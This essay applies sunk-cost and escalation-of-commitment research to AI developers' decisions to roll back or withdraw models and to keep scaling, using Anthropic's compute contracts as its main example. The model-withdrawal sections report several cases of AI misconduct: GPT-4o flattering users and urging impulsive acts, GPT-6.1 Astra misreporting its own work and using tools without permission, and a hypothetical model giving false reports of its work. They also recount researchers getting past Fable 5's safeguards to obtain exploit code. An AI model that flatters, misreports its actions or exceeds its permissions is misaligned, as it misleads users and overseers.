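# Sunk Costs in AI Development: Withdrawing One Model and Abandoning a Scaling Strategy

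## What a sunk cost is, and other reasons for not stopping

A sunk cost is money or effort that a person or firm has already spent, or must spend regardless of what it decides, and cannot recover. Economists teach that sunk costs should not affect decisions about what to do next, but people often let them. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this habit since the 1970s. They use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing or expanding a course of action after bad results because of what has already gone into it.

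Companies that develop artificial intelligence spend heavily before they know what they will get. A developer can train a model for months and then find that it behaves dangerously. It can withdraw that model and move on to the next. It can also conclude that the problem lies in how it makes models or in its plan to make them ever larger, and far more money depends on that plan than on any single model. A company that keeps going after reaching that conclusion may be doing so only because of what it has already spent. It may also have sound reasons, and an outsider can tell which only by separating several kinds of cost that people usually lump together.

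### The rule and its terms

Under the economists' rule, which decision researchers call deciding "on the margin", one weighs future costs against future benefits and picks the action whose benefits most outweigh its costs; past costs are irrelevant (Heath, 1995). Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate the rule with two friends who have tickets to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest and the other paid twelve dollars. When a blizzard begins, the winner wants to stay at home, but the friend insists on going so as not to waste the twelve dollars. The storm and the game are the same for both, and the money is gone whether the friend goes or not.

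Three other quantities do belong in the decision:

- An exit cost is a payment or loss that falls due only if one stops, such as a cancellation fee or severance pay.
- Forgone profit is the future earnings that one gives up by stopping. People describe it as a loss, and so it is, but it lies ahead and is a perfectly good reason to continue.
- Salvage value is what an asset is still worth in its next best use after the project ends. A machine that cost 50 and would sell for 30 represents a sunk cost of only 20.

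The rule then reduces to a short comparison. Let R be what the project will still bring in, C what it will cost to finish, S the salvage value and X the exit cost. Let K be the bills that fall due either way, and P the past spending. Continuing leaves the firm with R − C − K − P. Stopping leaves it with S − X − K − P. K and P stand on both sides and cancel, so the firm should continue if R − C is greater than S − X and stop if it is smaller. (All the future sums are best estimates, reduced to their value today.)

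Suppose a firm has spent 90 on a project that needs 20 more, and the finished product will bring in 15. Finishing would lose another 5 and stopping would lose nothing more, so the firm should stop.

Suppose instead that stopping triggers a payment of 10, perhaps a penalty to a customer who has ordered the product. Stopping then loses 10 and finishing still loses 5, so the firm should finish. A manager who does so commits no fallacy, however poor the project looks from outside. But if the contract requires the firm to pay the 10 whether it finishes or not, finishing loses 15 and stopping loses 10, so the firm should stop. The 10 is then a sunk cost even though the firm has not yet paid it.

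| When the payment of 10 falls due | Loss from finishing | Loss from stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 0 | Stop |
| Only if the firm stops | 5 | 10 | Finish |
| Whether or not it stops | 15 | 10 | Stop |

Contracts for computing capacity can take the form in the table's last row. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the buyer must pay for capacity whether or not it uses any. If the firm owes 10 but the supplier would release it for 6, only the 6 is sunk, because the firm must pay at least that much whatever it does. The other 4 is a cost of carrying on.

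A project can be a mistake from the start and still be worth finishing. If finishing costs another 20 and the product would bring in 35 rather than 15, the firm loses 75 overall if it finishes and 90 if it stops. The 15 it gains by finishing is the same 15 it forgoes by stopping, so an executive who lists it both as a benefit of continuing and as a cost of stopping has counted it twice.

Company accounts can also be misleading. A firm that abandons a half-built plant may report the whole 90 as a loss in the quarter when it stops, although it spent the money earlier. This write-off is not itself an exit cost, and it is a reason to continue only if it would trigger a new loss, for example by giving a lender the right to call in a loan.

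### Two founding experiments

The rule describes what people ought to do, but there is evidence that they do otherwise, beginning with two experiments of quite different design.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students role-play investment decisions at a company with falling income. The company had $10 million of extra development money to give to either its consumer products line or its industrial products line. Some students chose the line themselves, and others read that someone else had chosen it. All of them then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen line had recovered while the other kept losing money, or the reverse. Each student then divided a further $20 million between the two lines. The students who put the most into the chosen line were those who had picked it themselves and then watched it fail. In *Escalation of Commitment in Individual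 and Group Decision Making*, Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) summarise the pattern as one of responsibility, in which people add more to an investment after bad news if they, rather than a colleague, made the first decision.

The past spending was $10 million in every group, and the groups differed in who had chosen where to spend it. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of personal responsibility and doesn't show whether a larger sunk cost would have had a larger effect. The students also had no forecast of what the new money would earn, so no single division of the $20 million was the right one. The only evidence for escalation is the difference in how students divided the money when they faced the same company with the same results.

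That difference has been hard to reproduce. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave a Polish translation of Staw's text to 425 people and analysed the answers of 365, about 50% more than Staw had. Their participants put more money into whichever line was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, the researchers did not ask participants who chose for themselves to justify the choice in writing, as Staw had, and that step may have tied his students to it more firmly. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online register of replications, classes a 2022 attempt by other researchers as mixed, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which fixed its methods in advance, found partial support. The responsibility effect seems to be real under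 some conditions but much less dependable than its fame suggests.

In an experiment with real purchases, Arkes and Blumer sold 1982–83 season tickets for Ohio University's theatre to the first 60 people who came to the window to buy them. They randomly charged each person either the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, and told those who got a discount that it was part of a promotion. Every ticket covered the same ten plays. Each price had its own ticket colour, so the researchers could count the stubs from each group after every performance. They excluded six people who had come as couples, leaving 54 buyers, because partners with different discounts would have decided together whether to go.

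Over the first five plays, the full-price group used 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the three groups did not differ significantly (2.28, 1.84 and 2.18). If the price caused the early difference, its effect lasted about six months.

The evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The differences in the first half pass the usual 5 per cent threshold only because the researchers, who had predicted the direction, used a one-sided test; a two-sided test would have fallen just short. If attendance rose with the amount spent, the people who paid $13 should have behaved much like those who paid $15, but they behaved like those who paid $8. The full-price buyers may have differed from the others because they got no discount, rather than because they spent more. Still, the design is unusually clean,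 because prices were assigned at random.

The same paper's questionnaires show why the groups being compared should face the same future costs and benefits. In the best known, students imagined running an airline company that was 90 per cent of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar, when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last tenth of the money. Other students were asked whether they would spend their last $1 million on starting such a plane, with the rival's already on sale, and only 10 of 60 would. But the first group would probably get a better plane, since theirs would have cost $10 million in total rather than $1 million. Arkes and Blumer saw the problem and ran the second story again with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. This made the planes comparable, but the group starting afresh now had to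 spend ten times as much as the group finishing.

Their ski-trip question has a similar weakness. Students imagined that they had bought tickets for two trips on the same weekend, one to Michigan for $100 and one to Wisconsin for $50, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of the 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. But when others chose between the same two trips as a free prize, 44 of 86 also took the more expensive one, though they had spent nothing. Arkes and Blumer treated this as a check on whether it matters whose money is at stake. A simpler reading is that people take a high price as a sign of a good trip.

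### The test, and why companies are hard to put through it

A proper test for escalation therefore compares two people who face the same remaining costs, prospects and contracts, only one of whom has already spent money on the project or chosen it. If they decide differently, that history explains the difference. For a single company, the equivalent test is whether a newcomer who took over the project today, with all its assets and bills, would continue it.

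Real companies have no such twin, and their past spending legitimately changes their future. It leaves them with equipment and trained staff. It also brings the project closer to completion, so later experimenters separated the amount spent from closeness to completion. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, re-examined a well-known professional basketball dataset with this difficulty in mind, and stress explanations of apparent escalation that are compatible with rational behaviour by firms. Persistence after bad news is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of the sunk cost fallacy.

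Past spending may also influence the forecasts that go into the comparison. Arkes and Blumer repeated the radar plane question and asked for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the plane would succeed financially. Students whose version of the question had money already invested in the project gave an average of 41, and the others gave 34. The researchers could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue. Either way, a company can follow the rule exactly and still escalate if the people who estimate R are the people who spent P.

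### How developers train and save a model

Applying this to AI requires knowing what a developer still has when it stops, which depends on how it makes a model.

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets these values, and its first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of data, mostly text and computer code. After each batch of predictions, the training program measures the errors and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them. Many repetitions produce a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but is not yet much use as an assistant.

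Further training turns the base model into a product. An important part of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. For example, it might try to fix a software bug, with an automatic test to check the fix. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to a reward more likely. Those steps can include shortcuts that the designers never intended, so RL can introduce faults that the base model did not have.

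Both stages use training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into producing a model. Developers use specialised chips, electricity and time to provide it. Once a run has ended, they cannot recover the compute, but they still have the weights.

During training, developers periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from which training or use can resume. Checkpoints guard against hardware failures and also allow a rollback, which is a return to an earlier checkpoint or an earlier released model. If a fault appears during RL, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before it arose, or to the base model, and train again with different tasks or rewards. The developer loses only the compute used since that point. One base model can also be the starting point for several products, so withdrawing one of them need not waste the pretraining.

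### Four levels at which a developer can stop

A halting decision is a decision to pause, withdraw or abandon work. For an AI developer, that work may be a single model or something much larger that includes it.

When a company withdraws one model, it ends a training run, cancels a release or takes the model out of service. It then uses the same methods, staff and data centres for the next model.

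The training approach is the set of methods that successive models share, such as RL on long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision. A company that gives up an approach cannot simply go back to the last checkpoint, because other models trained the same way, including the next one, may have the same fault. It has to find another way to train, though it can still use the same chips.

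The company's scaling strategy is a level above the approach. It is the plan to improve the company's models and increase its revenue by training with ever more computing power. Data centres, long supply contracts and promises to investors depend on this plan, and companies have committed far more money to it than any one run costs. A company that abandons the strategy decides not to build the next, larger model at all, or to put it off for a long time.

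The widest level is the industry's build-out, the combined expansion of the leading developers and their suppliers of chips, power and buildings. The approach and strategy that the leading developers share can be called the development paradigm. No single company can halt it. That would take an agreement among companies, a law, or a loss of confidence among lenders and investors.

How much of an outlay is sunk depends on what is being stopped. When a company withdraws one model, the cost of its data centre does not affect the decision, since the building will be just as busy the week after. When the company considers giving up its scaling strategy, the data centre's salvage value matters, meaning what someone else would pay for it. If the whole industry stops, there may be no one left to buy or rent it. A figure for "what has been sunk into AI" therefore means little until one says exactly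 what is to stop.

People outside AI have also reasoned from a single project to a whole programme, some of them deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who argued around 1981 that nobody sensible would abort a $2.5 billion power station and that, by extension, no administration would abort a $200 billion national investment in nuclear energy. He said the trick was to have the steel and concrete in the ground before opponents noticed. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but it is only partly so, because concrete in the ground lowers the cost of finishing the station, which is a forward-looking reason to finish it. The argument for continuing the national programme is much weaker, because half-built stations do not make it cheaper to build ones not yet begun.

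### When pressure binds

Past commitments put pressure on every large organisation, but usually the pressure changes nothing. It is binding at a given level when future costs and benefits alone would favour stopping there and the pressure is strong enough to prevent it. In the example, a firm that finishes the project because stopping would cost it 10 is not under binding pressure, since finishing is the better choice. Neither is a firm that agonises over the 90 but stops anyway. A firm that faces no exit payment and still spends the 20 is under binding pressure.

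Whether a company should stop a project depends on whose costs and benefits count. Suppose a project will earn the company a clear profit of 15 but carries an expected harm of 40 to other people. The company would go ahead even if it had spent nothing so far, so it is not making a mistake about sunk costs. Society would be better off if it stopped, but curing the company of escalation would not help, because the project is profitable. In the strict sense, then, pressure is binding only when it leads the company to act against its own interests, after counting the fines, lawsuits and lost customers it can expect. Interests also differ inside the company, though to a lesser degree. An executive whose job depends on the plan has an exit cost that the shareholders do not share, and may continue for reasons that make sense only for the executive.

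Pressure not to stop can constrain a company's decisions at one level and be absent at another. When a company withdraws a faulty model, it shows that pressure did not prevent that withdrawal. It shows very little about whether pressure would prevent the company from abandoning its scaling strategy, because the strategy's data centres are still in use and its contracts are still in force. Prompt withdrawals may even protect the strategy, if they reassure customers and regulators that the company can deal with faults one model at a time.

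## What a developer loses by rolling back or withdrawing one model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute for a single training run of a frontier model, one at the leading edge of what AI can do, costs about $500 million. A developer that halts a model rarely loses that whole amount, because it keeps every checkpoint it has saved. But it can also lose sales and its lead over rivals, which often make up the larger part of the loss.

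Developers also spend most of their research money outside the final run. They first run many smaller experiments to find out which data, settings and rewards work, and they train some models that they never release. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Most of it went to research and development, and the final runs of released models used only a minority of that research compute. When a developer withdraws a model, much of what it learned from its experiments still applies to the next one, but an experiment that only found the best settings for the withdrawn model loses its value.

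### From a lost week to a lost product

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, define abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system, whether before or after release. They reviewed about 160 sources and sorted the reasons for stopping into six groups. The reasons include the cost and scarcity of compute, ethical concerns, legal risk and customers who don't want the product. They note that earlier research mostly covered systems already in use. Outsiders seldom hear about training runs that companies stop early, so the public cases are mostly the more expensive ones.

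In the least expensive cases, a developer resumes from an earlier checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. A fault in behaviour is harder to undo this way than a hardware failure, because engineers must work out when the fault began and find a checkpoint saved before then. The loss therefore depends on how long the fault went unnoticed, and hardly at all on how much the developer had spent on the run before the fault began.

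Returning to the base model loses more than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining. A developer that keeps only the base model may therefore keep the results of most of the computation but lose much of what made the model worth using.

If a developer aborts an RL run, it still has the base model. If it aborts pretraining, it has only a partly trained model, which it might continue training on different data or throw away. In both cases it keeps the data and the training code, and it has learned that this particular recipe fails. It can also move the chips to other work the same day, so it loses none of the compute it had set aside for the rest of the run.

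A developer that holds back a finished model has already paid for all the training. It now loses the profit the model would have earned, and weeks or months in which a rival may release something better. It can still train the model further, use it to test the next one, or let its own staff work with it if they can tolerate its fault.

Withdrawing a released model also affects customers, who may have built products on it. They may want their money back or decide that the supplier is unreliable. These exit costs grow the longer the model has been on sale.

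### An illustrative rollback

Suppose a hypothetical developer spends $300 million on twelve weeks of pretraining and plans ten weeks of RL at $20 million a week, for a total of $500 million. After eight weeks of RL, when it has spent $460 million, its testers find that the model gives false reports of its own work. They trace the fault to week six of RL, and the developer has a clean checkpoint from the end of week five. It expects the finished model to add $50 million a week to its profits, and it would permanently lose that amount for each week of delay.

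| What the developer does next | Compute still needed | Weeks to release | Extra compute | Profit lost to extra delay | Extra cost in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the faulty model | $40m | 2 | – | – | – |
| Returns to the week-five checkpoint | $100m | 5 | $60m | $150m | $210m |
| Returns to the base model | $200m | 10 | $160m | $400m | $560m |
| Starts pretraining again | $500m | 22 | $460m | $1,000m | $1,460m |

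Returning to the week-five checkpoint costs $210 million more than finishing. The developer should go back if releasing the faulty model would cost more than that in lost customers, repairs and legal claims. The comparison should not include the $460 million.

In every row, though, the extra compute equals what the developer has spent since the point it returns to. This is probably one reason past spending seems to matter so much. The money is gone, but repeating the work would cost about the same again. A manager who objects that a rollback "throws away $60 million" has the right amount but the wrong reason, because the relevant $60 million is the future cost of repeating the work. If the developer didn't need to repeat it, for instance because its next model was nearly ready, the amount would be wrong too.

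Delay costs more than compute throughout the table. The example exaggerates the difference, because a real developer's previous model keeps earning money and some customers wait. A developer that has paid for its chips in advance spends no extra cash on the repeat, but it loses whatever else the chips would have done in those weeks.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is a close rival of OpenAI, offers some evidence of what a lead is worth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. That was 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter, which he considers slow growth for Anthropic. He blames a period when customers disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is one commentator's reading, and he also mentions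 claims that usage dips in those months. If he is right, falling slightly behind for one quarter cost Anthropic more than a training run would.

### Halts at OpenAI and Google

When OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, it lost about as little as a developer can by withdrawing a released model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI made such updates. It took a base model it had already pretrained, fine-tuned it on examples of ideal answers, and then applied RL with several reward signals at once. For the April 2025 update, it added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them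 towards impulsive actions.

Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

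The company lost one round of training and, at least for a while, the memory improvements and fresher data included in the same update. It kept the base model and had the older version ready to run. The older version may also have been sycophantic, since Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes in how developers train models.

OpenAI gave up a whole product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 but cancelled it after internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September and set no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

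The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model does what people want. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which recounts the Journal's report, says that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named two problems. The model was less truthful in telling users what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services where that might be unsafe. Jain said training involves a trade-off, because a model that keeps within its limits can also become lazy and give up when it meets an obstacle.

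OpenAI had already used the training compute, so only future sales and future problems mattered to the decision to cancel GPT-6.1. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. Most customers who could not buy GPT-6.1 would presumably buy GPT-6 instead, so OpenAI lost only the difference in sales. It also lost an announcement for its annual developer conference, which opened the next day. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, in which case the pretraining still has a use. Cancelling was still a sacrifice, and Reporter.gr calls it rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety. But a company could also make this decision on commercial grounds alone, since an assistant that misreports its actions would soon annoy paying customers.

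Google also shelved a model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. It is hard to learn much from such a case without knowing the reason. A company may drop a model because it is unsafe or because a better one is nearly finished, and in the second case the company loses almost nothing.

### Users who want the old model back

GPT-4o later proved hard to withdraw even though OpenAI had a newer model. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, since most people use ChatGPT for free and could no longer choose it, but by then a protest like the one in August would not have threatened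 the company's sales.

In this episode, OpenAI risked losing subscriptions, not training compute, and it reduced that risk by waiting six months. A developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous can't wait that long.

The fault may also be something users like. Users responded well to the sycophantic update in its trial. A company that withdraws a model for flattering people too much should expect complaints from those who enjoyed the flattery, and its usual measures of customer satisfaction will make the withdrawal look like a mistake.

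### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw a model at a few minutes' notice. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners had access to Mythos 5, for defending computer systems. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce issued the order using its powers over exports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out all users.

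The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) remarked that it was strange for the trigger to come from one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. It reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

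The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic could fix the problem quickly because it did not have to change the model itself. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

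Anthropic also agreed to a set of security commitments before Commerce dropped the restrictions, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and a significant amount of compute for testing and research, and these obligations will continue long after the 18 days.

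The lost sales are hard to isolate. thezvi's figures imply that Anthropic's total revenue was about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or a little over $2 billion for an average 18 days. Fable 5's share of this was probably modest, because it had been on sale for three days and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Reuters ties the prospectus's warning of "material revenue losses" to an earlier dispute, in which the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

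Observers disagreed about how much the suspension hurt the planned stock market listing. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* argued that a company could hardly list at close to $1 trillion with a key product off the market. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central estimate of a listing in late 2026 at about $1.1 trillion. It gave the worst outcomes a higher probability because of the suspension, but most of that increase disappeared when the order ended.

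The larger loss may come from the chance of a repeat. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that similar restrictions could come again and could damage its reputation whatever the outcome. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release, for fear of losing billions in revenue to such an order. A developer that withdraws its own model can choose the moment, prepare a substitute and decide when to bring the model back. Anthropic could do none of this with Fable 5, so a developer would probably lose less in a voluntary withdrawal of the same length.

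### Weights that anyone can download

Withdrawal works only if the developer controls the copies. Some developers publish a model's weights, which anyone can then download, run and train further. The developer can delete its files and stop supporting the model, but it can't recall the copies people have already saved. In April 2024, 404 Media reported that a Microsoft team had released a model called WizardLM-2 and then taken it down because it hadn't been through the required toxicity test. By then other people had copied the model and reposted it.

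A developer that releases its weights openly loses little by withdrawing them, since it was giving them away, but withdrawing them achieves almost nothing. Anthropic's repair would not work either, because a classifier on the developer's servers can't protect a copy that runs somewhere else, and users can train away the model's built-in refusals. The last time a halt can have much effect is before release, when the developer can still hold back the finished model.

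### When the developer depends on the model

At some AI companies, models already write much of the code, including code used to build the next models. A company can withdraw such a model from customers without disrupting this work, unless its own staff lose access as well. A serious fault may require withdrawing it from staff, because a model that misreports its actions can do more damage inside the company's own systems than in a customer's chat window.

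While a model is withdrawn, its developer loses whatever advantage that model had over the best one its staff can still use. This also delays the next model, because staff work more slowly. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. For such a company, taking its best model away from its engineers could do much more harm than losing that model's sales.

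A rollback also leaves the model's past work in place. Code it wrote stays in the company's software until someone checks it. Its answers may also have been used to train other models. In its account of the GPT-4o updates, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Checking all this could take engineers a long time. But the developer needs to do it as soon as it learns of the fault, whether it withdraws the model or keeps using it, so the time required is not a reason to keep the model.

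### When rollback is cheap

A developer can reduce some of what it loses in a rollback by preparing for one. It needs a version from before the fault appeared, so it must save checkpoints often and test often enough to notice a change between them. It also needs an older model that customers and staff will accept in the meantime. OpenAI had one in April 2025, and it could have avoided much of the trouble that August by keeping GPT-4o available when it launched GPT-5. The developer must also hold every copy of the model, which is impossible once the weights have been published or stolen. The loss is smaller if the developer acts early, before customers have built products on the model and before code and answers the model wrote have spread through the company.

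Small, frequent updates easily meet these conditions, but a model far ahead of its predecessor does not meet them well, because the older version is a poor substitute and everyone who can use the new model soon comes to rely on it. A developer therefore loses more by rolling back after a bigger jump in ability, and a bigger jump is also more likely to bring faults nobody has seen before.

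## What companies have committed to scaling

A developer considering abandoning its scaling strategy has to consider money it has already spent, owes under contract, or only plans to spend. Money owed under contract can be a sunk cost, but planned spending can't, even if executives have announced it.

Anthropic has given an unusually full public account of its contracts because it had to describe them in the prospectus for its November 2026 Nasdaq listing. OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre plan, with the investment firms SoftBank and MGX and the cloud company Oracle, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports. The $500 billion is therefore a joint plan, not a debt that OpenAI owes.

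### Money already spent

Anthropic has spent far less than it has promised to spend. It spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts third-quarter spending at $9.9 billion. That makes about $26 billion in 21 months, when Anthropic's revenue was about $38 billion. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141 billion from investors and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

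The cloud companies that own the data centres have to spend earlier. They pay for land, buildings, power connections and chips before the first customer arrives, and earn back this capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) over years. Amazon, for example, has built a campus called Rainier that it uses only to train and run Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

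Amazon's spending on Rainier is not a cost to Anthropic when it decides whether to stop scaling. But Amazon passes the risk on to Anthropic through a contract that commits Anthropic to buying a minimum amount of computing over ten years.

### Money owed under contract

The contracts with Google and Amazon work much like the take-or-pay commitments described earlier. In a report carried by CNA, Reuters quotes a confidential draft of the prospectus, which it saw in September, in which Anthropic commits to minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of usage". Anthropic wrote of the Google contract, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon contract has similar terms. If Anthropic bought only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe the other $30 billion of its $110 billion minimum.

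The table combines the minimums in the November prospectus with slightly earlier figures for the chip designer Broadcom and the rocket company SpaceX, which now also sells computing capacity.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | At least $121.3bn | To July 2033 | It must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon, cloud | At least $110.0bn | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
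| Microsoft, cloud | At least $44.9bn | To June 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| Broadcom, chip leases | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX, cloud | Up to $120.5bn | To 2029 | By giving 90 days' notice, for most of the $84.5bn agreed by September |
| Google and others, later capacity | $125bn to $150bn, estimated | 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic has not fixed a dollar amount |

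Anthropic's minimum payments to the three cloud companies and its Broadcom leases come to about $437 billion. It would owe this money even if it decided never to train a larger model, provided the suppliers deliver the capacity.

The SpaceX deal is very different. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described its first version in May. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The reported total was accurate, but if Anthropic had left, it would have owed only about three more monthly payments, or $3.75 billion.

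A developer can probably leave a contract more cheaply before the supplier finishes construction. Anthropic pays for capacity as suppliers deliver it, and Sean points out that it can cancel any block that Microsoft fails to deliver. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from others was arriving late.

Companies sign long-term computing contracts because short-term capacity costs much more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, along with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. By signing for ten years, it gets a lower price but gives up some of its freedom to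 stop. That can be a sensible trade, and nothing is sunk on the day of signing.

The contracts do not threaten to bankrupt Anthropic soon, either. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) uses figures from the 10 November amendment, which lists $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027. At the start of that year Anthropic had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, and it then raised about another $79 billion by selling shares. That would cover roughly three years of bills at that rate without any revenue, though the bills will grow as more capacity arrives and the company also has staff and other costs.

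### Why the published totals differ

Between September and November 2026, the press reported totals for Anthropic's commitments ranging from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. Most of these totals are correct, but they measure different things.

The total of $518 billion comes from the September draft and covers six partners. CNA lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom's leases, up to $84.5 billion for Musk's AI company xAI (an earlier stage of the SpaceX deal) and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for $414 billion, or 80 per cent. Anthropic described the same share as non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.

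Several deals had grown by the time Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. The cloud figure includes the whole SpaceX deal, most of which Anthropic could probably cancel, and contracts of up to $86 billion with two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Adding only the Broadcom leases to the cloud purchases gives about $637 billion, the total in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

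MarketWatch's $807 billion figure mixes firm commitments with possible spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. It equals the sum of the $637 billion, AMD's $20 billion and the upper estimate of $150 billion for later Google capacity, which may be how MarketWatch calculated it.

The lowest total, $417 billion, appears in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarises a Fortune article. This total covers agreements lasting from one to 20 years, and the $567 billion in the title includes up to $150 billion more for later capacity. UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Anthropic signed its Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026, so the figure either leaves them out or has the wrong date.

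Anthropic left its total for purchase commitments and leases blank in October. On 2 November it gave the total as $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of 30 September. On 10 November it raised those figures to $900.9 billion and $70.7 billion. Nearly all of the money is for compute and infrastructure.

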